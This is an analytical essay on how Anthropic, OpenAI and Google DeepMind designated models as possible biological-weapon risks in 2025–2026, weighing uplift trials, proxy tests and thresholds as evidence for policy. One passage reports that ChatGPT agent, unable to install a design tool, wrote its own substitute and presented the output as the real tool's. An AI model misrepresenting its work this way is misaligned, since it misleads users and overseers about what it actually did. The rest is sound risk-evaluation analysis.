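# AI companies' precautionary biological-risk designations as evidence for policy

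## What the companies announced in 2025, and the terms they used

A precautionary biological-risk designation is an AI company's decision to put a model under stricter protections because the company cannot rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. (A model is the trained system behind a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT.) Three leading developers took steps of this kind between May and August 2025, though none claimed to have shown that its model was dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it had never used before. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5, and Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered an early warning.

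### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

All three companies were applying safety frameworks they had already written. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections the company will add once a model has them. METR, a non-profit that works on AI safety, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

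The core of a framework is a promise that if a model can do a certain thing, known as the capability threshold, the company will have certain protections in place before release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, fixed in advance, that signals a meaningful rise in risk under the existing protections and therefore a need for stronger ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares this with other ways of setting thresholds. Thresholds based on ability are a compromise between the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and the probability of a catastrophe, which is what people actually care about but nobody can estimate reliably.

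Anthropic calls its standard protections ASL-2, for AI Safety Level 2, and every Anthropic model before Claude Opus 4 ran under them. Under ASL-2, the company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and defends its systems against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds AI systems that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. It also adds stronger security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who had them could run the model without any safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two similar requirements for models in its "High" category.

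The companies wrote these frameworks themselves. Anthropic can rewrite its policy and has since done so several times. It still calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework", though California now requires large developers to publish a similar framework.

### Why both thresholds concern novices

Anthropic named its threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold once it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in making, acquiring or using such weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the corresponding category High capability. A model in this category can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help they could not otherwise get, that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats".

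"Novice" is slightly misleading, because both companies have in mind a determined graduate who lacks specialist training. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's example is a person with an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic also assumes that the attacker has funding and up to a year to work.

Few people are trained virologists, and those who are already have much of the relevant skill. If a model could stand in for that training, far more people could attempt an attack. Anthropic gave this as its reason for worrying more about novices than experts, and added that it saw no clear grounds to expect defences to improve by as much. OpenAI tied its High category to more likely and more frequent biological or chemical terrorism with known agents. Its framework covers only harm that leaves thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or causes hundreds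 of billions of dollars of damage. Both companies put help for experts and state programmes under a separate, higher threshold. According to a Frontier Model Forum brief, six large developers had settled on small variations of the novice threshold by May 2025. The Forum acknowledged that information may not be enough, since an attacker would still need a laboratory and materials. It therefore recommended treating the threshold mainly as a trigger for further assessment or safeguards.

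Neither definition quantifies "significantly" or "meaningfully". A commentator on the web forum LessWrong objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High capability might mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The objection seems fair, and the companies partly accept it. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a somewhat more specific list of abilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections, but treats the list as sensitive and shares it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

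### Uplift, proxy tasks and system cards

The thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. In an invented example, if 10 in 100 biology graduates can complete a laboratory procedure using a search engine, and 25 in 100 can do it with a model's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model that recites a textbook perfectly may give no uplift to someone who already has the textbook.

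Whether a model crosses a threshold depends heavily on what counts as ordinary resources. Anthropic compared its models with what an attacker could find online in 2023, and OpenAI with the tools available in 2021. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed year is attractive because if developers compared each new model with everything already on the market, including last year's models, every release could look like a small step while the total help available grew large. But a fixed year also makes a designation easy to misread. A company that places a new model above such a threshold is claiming (or declining to deny) that the model adds a good deal to what the internet offered a few years ago, without claiming that it adds much to what a novice could already get from a rival's product.

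Companies estimate uplift with proxy tasks, which are harmless or partial tasks that require some of the same knowledge and skill as building a weapon, because measuring uplift directly would mean asking volunteers to build one. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), for example, mentions laboratory studies that measure how well novices do on harmless substitutes. Cheaper proxies include written questions about why an experiment failed and how to fix it.

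Proxy tasks are better at showing safety than at showing danger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) explains that multiple-choice questions test information that an attacker would need but that would not suffice for an attack. A model that fails them is therefore unlikely to be much use to an attacker, but one that passes might be of great use or very little, because the questions leave out the hands-on work, the materials and the many ways a real project can go wrong. As models improve and begin to pass, companies lose their evidence of safety without gaining proof of danger, which is why they make precautionary designations.

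The public learns about these tests mainly from the system card, a report that a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Google calls it a "model card". Outside specialists run some of the tests, but the company decides which to commission and what to publish.

### The announcements, May to August 2025

Anthropic had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ordinary protections, though it noticed some improvement on proxy tasks related to biological weapons. It then decided to give its next and most advanced model stricter protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons: the company wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it wanted to start improving them early. Claude Opus 4 followed in May 2025. After testing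 it, Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and called its use of the stricter protections precautionary. Anthropic added in its launch announcement that it might remove or adjust them if further study showed that the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic was already planning to apply ASL-3 before it had finished testing the model, so the decision was partly a rehearsal and partly a response to results, which matters to anyone using the announcement as evidence. Its 2025 policy also supported applying ASL-3, because the company had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold and, if it could not, would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote to that rule, Anthropic anticipates a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still cannot rule out the risk to its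 satisfaction.

A month later, on 18 June 2025, OpenAI forecast that its coming models would reach High capability in biology, and wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before settling on safeguards. It acknowledged in the same post that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how a person would make a weapon. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user, and treated it as High. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that a novice would get meaningful help from the model in causing severe biological harm, and described its decision as precautionary.

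OpenAI wrote that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of the category. It believed that recent gains, though each might look minor, together "can move the model across the High capability threshold". This went somewhat further than Anthropic, which had declined to say that its model was below the threshold, because OpenAI suggested that a model might already have crossed it. Under OpenAI's procedure, which also differs from Anthropic's, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs test scores and all other available evidence, then makes a recommendation that the company's leaders can accept or reject.

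Google DeepMind's statement, published on 1 August, was the weakest of the three. Its framework calls capability thresholds critical capability levels, and the company sets an alert below each one to give it notice that a model is approaching the level (Google DeepMind, 2024). Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert for "CBRN Uplift Level 1", the level at which a model could significantly assist an actor with few resources and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind wrote that "further study is required" to determine whether the model had reached the level itself. It added safeguards under an approach it also called precautionary, and noted that real-world attacks of this kind are prone to failure and require restricted materials and specialised skills. Outsiders can learn less from an alert designed to trigger early than from a designation,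 although the practical response in this case was similar.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies the High category to gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model within the GPT-5 system. Its sentence about lacking definitive evidence is almost identical to the one from three weeks earlier.

Anthropic said it would *act as though* its model had passed the threshold, and OpenAI decided to *treat* its models as High. Neither company wrote that its model had in fact passed the threshold. Early summaries kept this distinction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. People retelling this can easily lose the distinction by shortening "could not rule out that it helps make bioweapons" to "helps make bioweapons".

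### Danger, marketing or caution

A designation can be read as evidence of danger, because the company knows its model better than anyone, ran the tests, and was worried enough by the results to act. A sceptic will read it as marketing, because saying a model is too powerful for ordinary safeguards makes the product sound impressive and its maker sound responsible. A third reader will see plain caution, which implies no particular belief about what the model can do. A careful organisation might make the same decision whenever a mistake could be very harmful and the protections are affordable.

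More than one of these readings can be true at once. A company can get worrying results, be unsure what they mean, and also see that announcing them won't hurt its reputation. Its motive also doesn't determine whether it is right about the biology. The open questions are how much of a designation each reading explains, and whether the remaining evidence of danger is enough to support a law.

Lawmakers have a particular stake in the answer because they have little other evidence. Before a release, almost nobody outside the company can examine the model. Much of the testing uses special versions that do not refuse dangerous requests and are never released to the public. Companies often keep the details secret for good reason. Google DeepMind withheld the attack scenarios behind its tests to prevent misuse, and OpenAI reserves the right to summarise or redact its results. Legislators usually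 read the same system card as everyone else, but some officials see more. OpenAI works with government testing bodies in the United States and Britain, and Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to notify a US government entity whenever a model needed more than ASL-2.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Companies make precautionary designations while the data are still inconclusive, and they have a commercial interest in how policymakers interpret those designations.

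## Anthropic's failure to rule out danger: Claude Opus 4 and its successors

Anthropic ran tests that could have shown Claude Opus 4 was clearly below the CBRN-3 threshold, but the model's scores were too high. Anthropic's policy required evidence of safety, so an unclear result was enough to trigger ASL-3. More than a year later, with much stronger models on sale, Anthropic still described it as uncertain whether the threshold had been crossed.

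### Rule-out, rule-in and the zone between them

A rule-out is a score low enough to show that a model has not reached a threshold, and a rule-in is a score high enough to show that it has. Scores in between are inconclusive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models gives a rule-out of below 50% and a rule-in of above 80% for two virology tasks, so a model that scored 65% would need further evaluation.

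Anthropic's 2025 policy treated a model that stayed in this zone as though it had passed the threshold, so two models that score 65% and 95% may end up under the same protections, although 65% is weak evidence of danger and 95% is much stronger. Medicines regulators similarly require a company to show that a drug is safe before selling it.

In 2025 Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 and kept it under ASL-2. The threshold for ruling out danger was therefore not so low that every model failed, which would have made the rule meaningless. Anthropic did make the process more cautious in other respects. It tested several snapshots of each model, saved at different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without the usual training to refuse. Its decision-makers then saw every score that any snapshot had achieved. One internal team wrote the report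 on the model's abilities and another criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

Anthropic concentrated on ruling out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 and the next level up, ASL-4, for both models. Ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4 was not a priority, which fits the company's earlier decision to give its next top model ASL-3 protections in any case.

### The planning trial

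Only one of the ASL-3 tests had a control group, and that test was done entirely on paper. Anthropic recruited participants through two contractors, put them in groups of eight to ten, and gave them up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had ordinary internet resources, while other participants also had either Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

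The internet control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%, and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic calculates uplift here by dividing a model group's score by the control group's, which gives 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. (The rounded scores give 1.68 and 2.52.) The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had reached 1.53×. All participants made critical failures, so even a plan that scored 63% would presumably not work.

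Anthropic's threat analysis had set the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8×. It expected significant additional risk at an uplift of 5× or more, or at a raw-score gain of 0.8 or more. Opus 4's uplift was below the 2.8× limit, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3.

The error bars support this, though it looks odd. If the internet group's true average was 22.5% instead of 25%, the Opus 4 group's 63% would be 2.8 times as high. That difference of 2.5 percentage points is well within the internet group's error of 13 points.

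Anthropic does not say what the ± stands for. Suppose that it gives a range for each group's true average. Taking the two ranges at their extremes gives:

- a lowest uplift of (63 − 13) ÷ (25 + 13), or about 1.3×
- a highest uplift of (63 + 13) ÷ (25 − 13), or about 6.3×

The true uplift could then be smaller than Sonnet 3.7's measured result or larger than the 5× mark. But both groups are unlikely to be off by the full amount in opposite directions, and the usual way of combining independent errors narrows the range to about 1.4× to 4.4×. If the ± instead describes how much individual participants differed, the averages are more precise, and with nine people in each group a 95% interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1.75× to 3.6×. All of these ranges include the 2.8× line.

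A trial of this size had little chance of clearing a model that came anywhere near the line. Even Sonnet 4, if the ± is a range for the average, could have a true uplift of anywhere from 0.9× to 3.0×. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 all the same, so it cannot have relied on the trial's statistics alone. (The participants with Sonnet 4 also used an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic thought was probably weaker.)

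The thresholds for significant risk, a 5× uplift and a gain of 0.8, have a different problem, because the trial may have been unable to reach them. Anthropic does not state the range of the scale, but the percentages suggest that scores stop at 100%. If they do, a control group at 25% limits the uplift to 100 ÷ 25 = 4× and the gain to 0.75. Both thresholds can be reached only if the control group averages 20% or less, and at exactly 20% both require a perfect score. With that ceiling, the trial could have ended in "acceptable" or "unclear" but never in "significant risk", however good the model was, so a sceptic should not read 2.53× as only halfway to significant risk.

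A better sceptical argument is that a written plan is a long way from a weapon. Anthropic agreed that paper trials are "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts. They leave out access to materials and the attacker's persistence and tacit knowledge (practical skill that is usually learned by doing and hard to put into words). Anthropic used a similar limit anyway, to be conservative.

The trial supports the narrower claim that people with Opus 4 wrote much better plans than people without it. The gap was 38 points, about twice the combined error of 18 points. The trial could not measure whether that gap would persist in a laboratory.

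### What the other tests added

Anthropic's remaining tests pointed in different directions. The table gives the results for which it published a mark.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Rule-out below 50%; rule-in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Rule-out below 50%; rule-in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
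| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge | Level with experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| General laboratory skills | Human level on all 4 question sets | 3 | 0 |

The virology tasks came closest to a positive finding. Anthropic developed them with Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science. The model works as an agent, using tools to do lengthy design and laboratory planning, and succeeds only if it gets every part right. Opus 4 scored 83% on task 1, above the rule-in threshold for ASL-3, but Anthropic wrote only that the scores increased its level of concern.

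That restraint seems reasonable. The 83% is the best of five attempts, and a novice given five different answers would not know which one to trust. One proxy task also covers only part of the work. Still, the restraint means a rule-in on a single test did not count as a rule-in for the threshold.

Anthropic also did not apply the rule-out strictly. Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both tasks, which put it in the unsettled zone. Anthropic cleared it partly because it was below the *rule-in*, which is an easier condition to meet. The numbers informed an overall judgement about each model but did not determine the designation by themselves.

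Much of that judgement came from experts. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning the models, an exercise known as red-teaming. They gave an opinion, not a score, on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 would meaningfully increase the risk. They noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, and only modest improvements from Sonnet 4. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped "many actors" from succeeding. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. These informed opinions deserve some weight, but specialists can get more out of a model than novices can.

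The knowledge tests showed less difference between the models. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test combines text and images, and a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Opus 4 beat the expert average, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released under ASL-2. Anthropic therefore considered the test saturated, meaning that models had become too good at it for their scores to show differences between them.

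Another test used 33 questions about biological weapons, written by Deloitte staff and answered in 2024 by people with relevant doctorates. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, the same number as Sonnet 4 and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. By this measure, the designated model was no more dangerous than the models Anthropic had cleared. Anthropic gave the result little weight because the human marking was unreliable. It had sound reasons for discounting both this reassuring result and the alarming one.

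In another SecureBio test, models had to design genetic sequences that would both work and escape the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Models managed one or the other, but none managed both.

Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessors on long tasks and in expert assessments, and roughly matched them on specialist questions. These results are enough to explain why Anthropic treated it differently from Sonnet 4, but they fall well short of showing that a science graduate with Opus 4 could make a weapon. Anthropic named two uncertainties that the tests could not resolve. The first was how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Surveyed experts generally agreed that it matters, but some thought that people overstate it as a barrier. The second was how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, for which Anthropic's best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

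### How a provisional measure became a standing rule

In May 2025, Anthropic was still determining whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. It had little reason to finish that work after releasing its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, in August 2025, again under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure", according to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025).

The policy required new testing only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment. A model qualified if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better methods) or six months' worth of further improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Opus 4's designation in effect carried over to it, although Opus 4's own status was unresolved. Anthropic voluntarily ran automated tests on Opus 4.1, but held no human trials and concentrated on ruling out ASL-4. Opus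 4.1 scored 86% on virology task 1 and 67% on task 2, compared with Opus 4's 72% on task 2.

By February 2026, Anthropic's explanation no longer included the word "precautionary". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 attributes the ASL-3 protections to "the model's demonstrated capabilities". Another document from the same month makes clear that Anthropic had still not shown the danger, although a reader could easily take this phrase to mean that it had.

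Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models together. It explains that since the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic had required ASL-3 for every model with similar or greater general capabilities, as measured by automated tests. Anthropic reserved the more expensive planning trial for models below the frontier, where it still had to decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3.

It is sensible for a company to pay for a trial only if the result might change a decision. But this leaves outsiders without new evidence of this kind on the models they most want to know about. The planning trial entry for Opus 4.6 is Opus 4's result from the year before, and the ASL-3 red-teaming entry is also Opus 4's.

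The same table labels 2.8× the "ASL-3 threshold". In May 2025, 2.8× was the top of the acceptable range, and significant risk started only at 5×. Readers who see only the later version will conclude that Opus 4 got ASL-3 despite scoring below the threshold, and won't learn that Anthropic had originally treated the range between 2.8× and 5× as uncertain.

Anthropic wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk that Opus 4 and its more advanced models actually posed. It gave three reasons:

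- it did not know enough about who the attackers would be or how skilled they were
- experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge
- it could test only proxy tasks, never the dangerous tasks themselves

These are much the same gaps as in May 2025. Nine months of stronger models and higher scores had not closed them, and probably could not have, because a score of 91% on a virology task (as Opus 4.6 achieved on task 2) is no better a measure of an attacker's manual skill than a score of 72%. Anthropic concluded that its ASL-3 models "potentially do" meet the novice threshold. It rated its overall contribution to catastrophic risk in this category "very low but not negligible", but that rating covers models with their protections switched on.

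In February 2026, the models still at ASL-2 included Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5 and older models less capable than Sonnet 4. Anthropic believed that these models added little catastrophic risk even if an attacker had full access to them. Haiku 4.5 scored 76% on virology task 1, close to the 2025 rule-in threshold of 80% and far above the rule-out threshold of 50%. Applied strictly, those thresholds would have left its risk unresolved on this task, so Anthropic must have relied on other evidence to clear it.

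The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 as an ASL-3 model, but that its process was breaking down and the company was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5. These opinions are compatible because placing a model at ASL-3 had become easy. Every model at least as capable as Opus 4 went there, and the hard decisions now concerned the next threshold.

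### CB-1 and the models of 2026

Anthropic also changed the policy. Version 2.2 applied to Opus 4, but Version 3, from February 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, while each system card explains what a new model changes. According to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new version. The notes describe less emphasis on ruling danger in or out and more on the overall level of risk.

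The new policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3, but covers only "non-novel" (already known) chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic left out radiological and nuclear weapons because access to materials limits them more than knowledge does. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and far more capable attackers.

For CB-1, Anthropic settled on saying that it "treats" a model as having the capability. In its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. (Mythos 5 is for vetted users. Claude Fable 5, which is on general sale, is the same underlying model with extra safeguards.) Anthropic's tests were consistent with Mythos 5 giving specific, actionable information that would save even experts substantial time, so it treated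 the model as having CB-1 capabilities and applied the matching protections. The notes in *Section 2* put the earlier Mythos Preview under the heading "Threshold Likely Crossed", which is firmer than anything Anthropic wrote about CB-1 in the June card.

| Date | Model | Anthropic's wording on the novice threshold | Tests with human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | "cannot rule out" | Planning trial and red-teaming |
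| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | "precautionary measure" | None |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "potentially" meets it | No new planning trial |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | "treat" as having CB-1 | Red-teaming and expert trials |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | "conservatively treated" | None |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | "has" CB-1; "may cross" | Red-teaming and a team exercise |

Anthropic's designation of Claude Opus 5 rests on its earlier designations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports only automated tests. It argues for CB-1 on the grounds that Opus 5 is broadly more capable than models such as Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had already treated as having the capability. Sonnet 4.6 had ASL-3 protections under the rule that covered every model at least as capable as Opus 4. The designation therefore traces back to Opus 4 and to a planning trial, with eight to ten people per group, whose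 result Anthropic had called inconclusive. This is fine as a policy for protections, but each new designation adds no evidence, so counting five or six of them as separate findings counts the same finding repeatedly.

There is some evidence about Mythos 5 and its successor, but it fits the CB-1 threshold poorly, because CB-1 is about novices and Anthropic's stated reason for Mythos 5 was that the model saves time for experts, who can check its output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while other users carried the errors forward. The model was also too optimistic in its first plans, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Such help could leave a novice stuck but confident, which counts against the model meeting CB-1.

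The automated tests no longer help much either. Mythos 5.1 scored 81% on virology task 1, slightly less than Opus 4's 83% sixteen months earlier, although it is a far stronger model overall. Anthropic may have changed how it runs or reports the task, so the two figures might not be strictly comparable. Even so, a test on which both models score about the same cannot show how much closer the newer one is to the threshold. In 2025 Anthropic treated a score above 80% as a rule-in for ASL-3, but it now calls such a score "notable".

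The September document contains Anthropic's strongest statement that a model has reached the threshold, but that statement is about Mythos 5.1 and doesn't settle whether Opus 4 had passed in May 2025. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", and added that it held its judgement on chemical and biological risks with some uncertainty. Later in the document, it repeated that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and concluded from the automated tests and other evidence that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" it. This later wording fits the evidence better than the summary does.

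Anthropic has been fairly open about why it stopped pressing for an answer. It wrote in June that once the protections are in place, whether a model has crossed the threshold is "less load-bearing" for its risk assessment, and that it may analyse the question in less detail. This is reasonable for a company deciding how to release a product, but it leaves a legislator who wants to know whether the danger is real with little more evidence than the company had in 2025.

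### CB-2, where doubt no longer triggers the next level

In 2025 Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 was well short of its higher threshold, which it called CBRN-4. By February 2026 it found ruling out CBRN-4 for Opus 4.6 "less clear" than it would have liked, and it acknowledged substantial uncertainty. It still decided that the model was below the threshold, partly because experts who used it in a trial produced protocols with critical errors.

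Anthropic replaced CBRN-4 with CB-2, then reworded CB-2 in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and called the change a clarification. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, the earlier text was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while under version 3.3 a model reaches CB-2 only if it can functionally substitute for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish.

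The threshold's wording soon mattered. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, because the model was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes to replace most world-class experts. In the same passage it wrote that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That is a form of assistance, so the model would have been much harder to place below a threshold about assistance than below one about replacing experts.

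The strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise. Anthropic paired six biologists with doctorates with experts in using AI, and asked each pair to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. With only five or six teams in each exercise, the difference between the two results may well be due to chance.

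These judgements depend heavily on such human exercises, a point that MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also raises. For example, Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several automated biology tests, yet Anthropic judged it the weaker model, partly because of a harmless protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs that Anthropic had asked for, but Opus 5 did not do so in either of its two attempts.

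In 2025 Anthropic moved Opus 4 up a level because of a result it could not interpret. In 2026 it called its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, but still placed the model below the threshold. It responded to the doubt with new restrictions on advanced biology research in Fable 5 and by limiting Mythos 5 to vetted users, but it made those choices case by case. In September 2026 it again judged that a new model, Mythos 5.1, had not crossed CB-2.

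One likely explanation is practical, though Anthropic does not offer it. The ASL-3 protections were nearly ready when Opus 4 arrived, so assuming that the model didn't need them would have saved the company relatively little. The attackers considered under CB-2 include states, and Anthropic admitted that a determined and sophisticated attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic was still developing its protections against this. If it had to treat every model it was unsure about as having crossed CB-2, it might have been unable to release Mythos 5.

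## OpenAI's "High" category without definitive evidence, and what other developers did

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to assume a model had dangerous capabilities if it could not rule them out. OpenAI left more to judgement. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High, although the model's biology scores were close to those of o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier without that designation.

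### How OpenAI decides that a model is High

OpenAI starts with automated tests. Most have an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a category. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the Group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study. A board committee oversees the leaders' final decision.

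ChatGPT agent doesn't fit neatly into any of these outcomes, though OpenAI's list is not exhaustive and the Group was free to recommend something else. Calling a model High could mean that it can meaningfully help a novice, that it might be able to, or that OpenAI will handle it as if it could. A good enough trial could show whether a model gives such help. The claim that it *might* is much weaker, and may be true only because the tests are poor. Handling the model as High is a decision about safeguards, so no test result can make it false. In July 2025, OpenAI suggested that ChatGPT agent might give such help, but committed only to handling it as High.

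OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and stronger security for the weights, before it releases a High model. The Safety Advisory Group judges what is sufficient. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI ran every conversation through a fast classifier that detected biology content, then used a second model to determine whether the user could see the answer. On deliberately difficult examples, the second model flagged 84% of the content it should have, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI also banned suspicious accounts and planned a separate programme to give vetted biologists fuller answers.

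### The tests behind the July 2025 decision

Most of OpenAI's automated tests checked whether the model could help troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI compared the scores with those of human experts. A "consensus" score below is what a person would get by always giving the experts' most common answer.

| Test | Experts | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions, some with images | Average 40% | Above average, but no better than earlier models |
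| 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols | Median 42%; consensus 54% | Highest of the models, but below both marks |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80th percentile 63%; consensus 80% | Between the two marks |
| Long answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | No expert score | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 |

None of this clearly separates the agent from its predecessors. Even GPT-4o, a much weaker model from 2024, beat the average expert on the virology questions. On the protocol questions, OpenAI originally gave o3 a score of 43%, which would have put it just above the median expert. It lowered that score after doing more to exclude answers the model could have found online.

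The seven biosecurity experts who used the agent were more impressed. Each spent three to five hours with a version that had not been trained to refuse, and on average they gave it about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. They saw the most benefit for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. A less experienced user would still need practical skill and judgement, because the model got details wrong that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts still worried about resourceful, persistent novices.

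The non-profit SecureBio found that the agent performed about as well as o3, except on tasks that required it to find and combine many sources, where it did better. On 25 selected virology questions, the agent succeeded and failed on the same kinds of question as o3. On two smaller sets it did worse than o3, apparently because the product changed during testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

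A score of four out of ten is thin evidence. A model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, which was o3's average, would still get four or more right about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours almost any other model in the comparison. But the result is consistent with what two SecureBio virologists noticed in about ten hours of use. The agent gave more accurate citations than earlier models, found obscure publications more easily and handled requests with several parts at once, all work that a novice would otherwise have to do. In another exercise, the agent failed to install a design tool, wrote its own substitute and presented the output as the real tool's, a mistake that a novice might well miss.

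### What the novice quizzes measured

OpenAI ran one experiment with novices, who took two one-hour quizzes about known biological agents. They could use search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. Most were contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 ± 9.0 |
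| Second agent | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 ± 12.2 |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI published the intervals for the scores, and the intervals for the differences follow from them if the errors are independent. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

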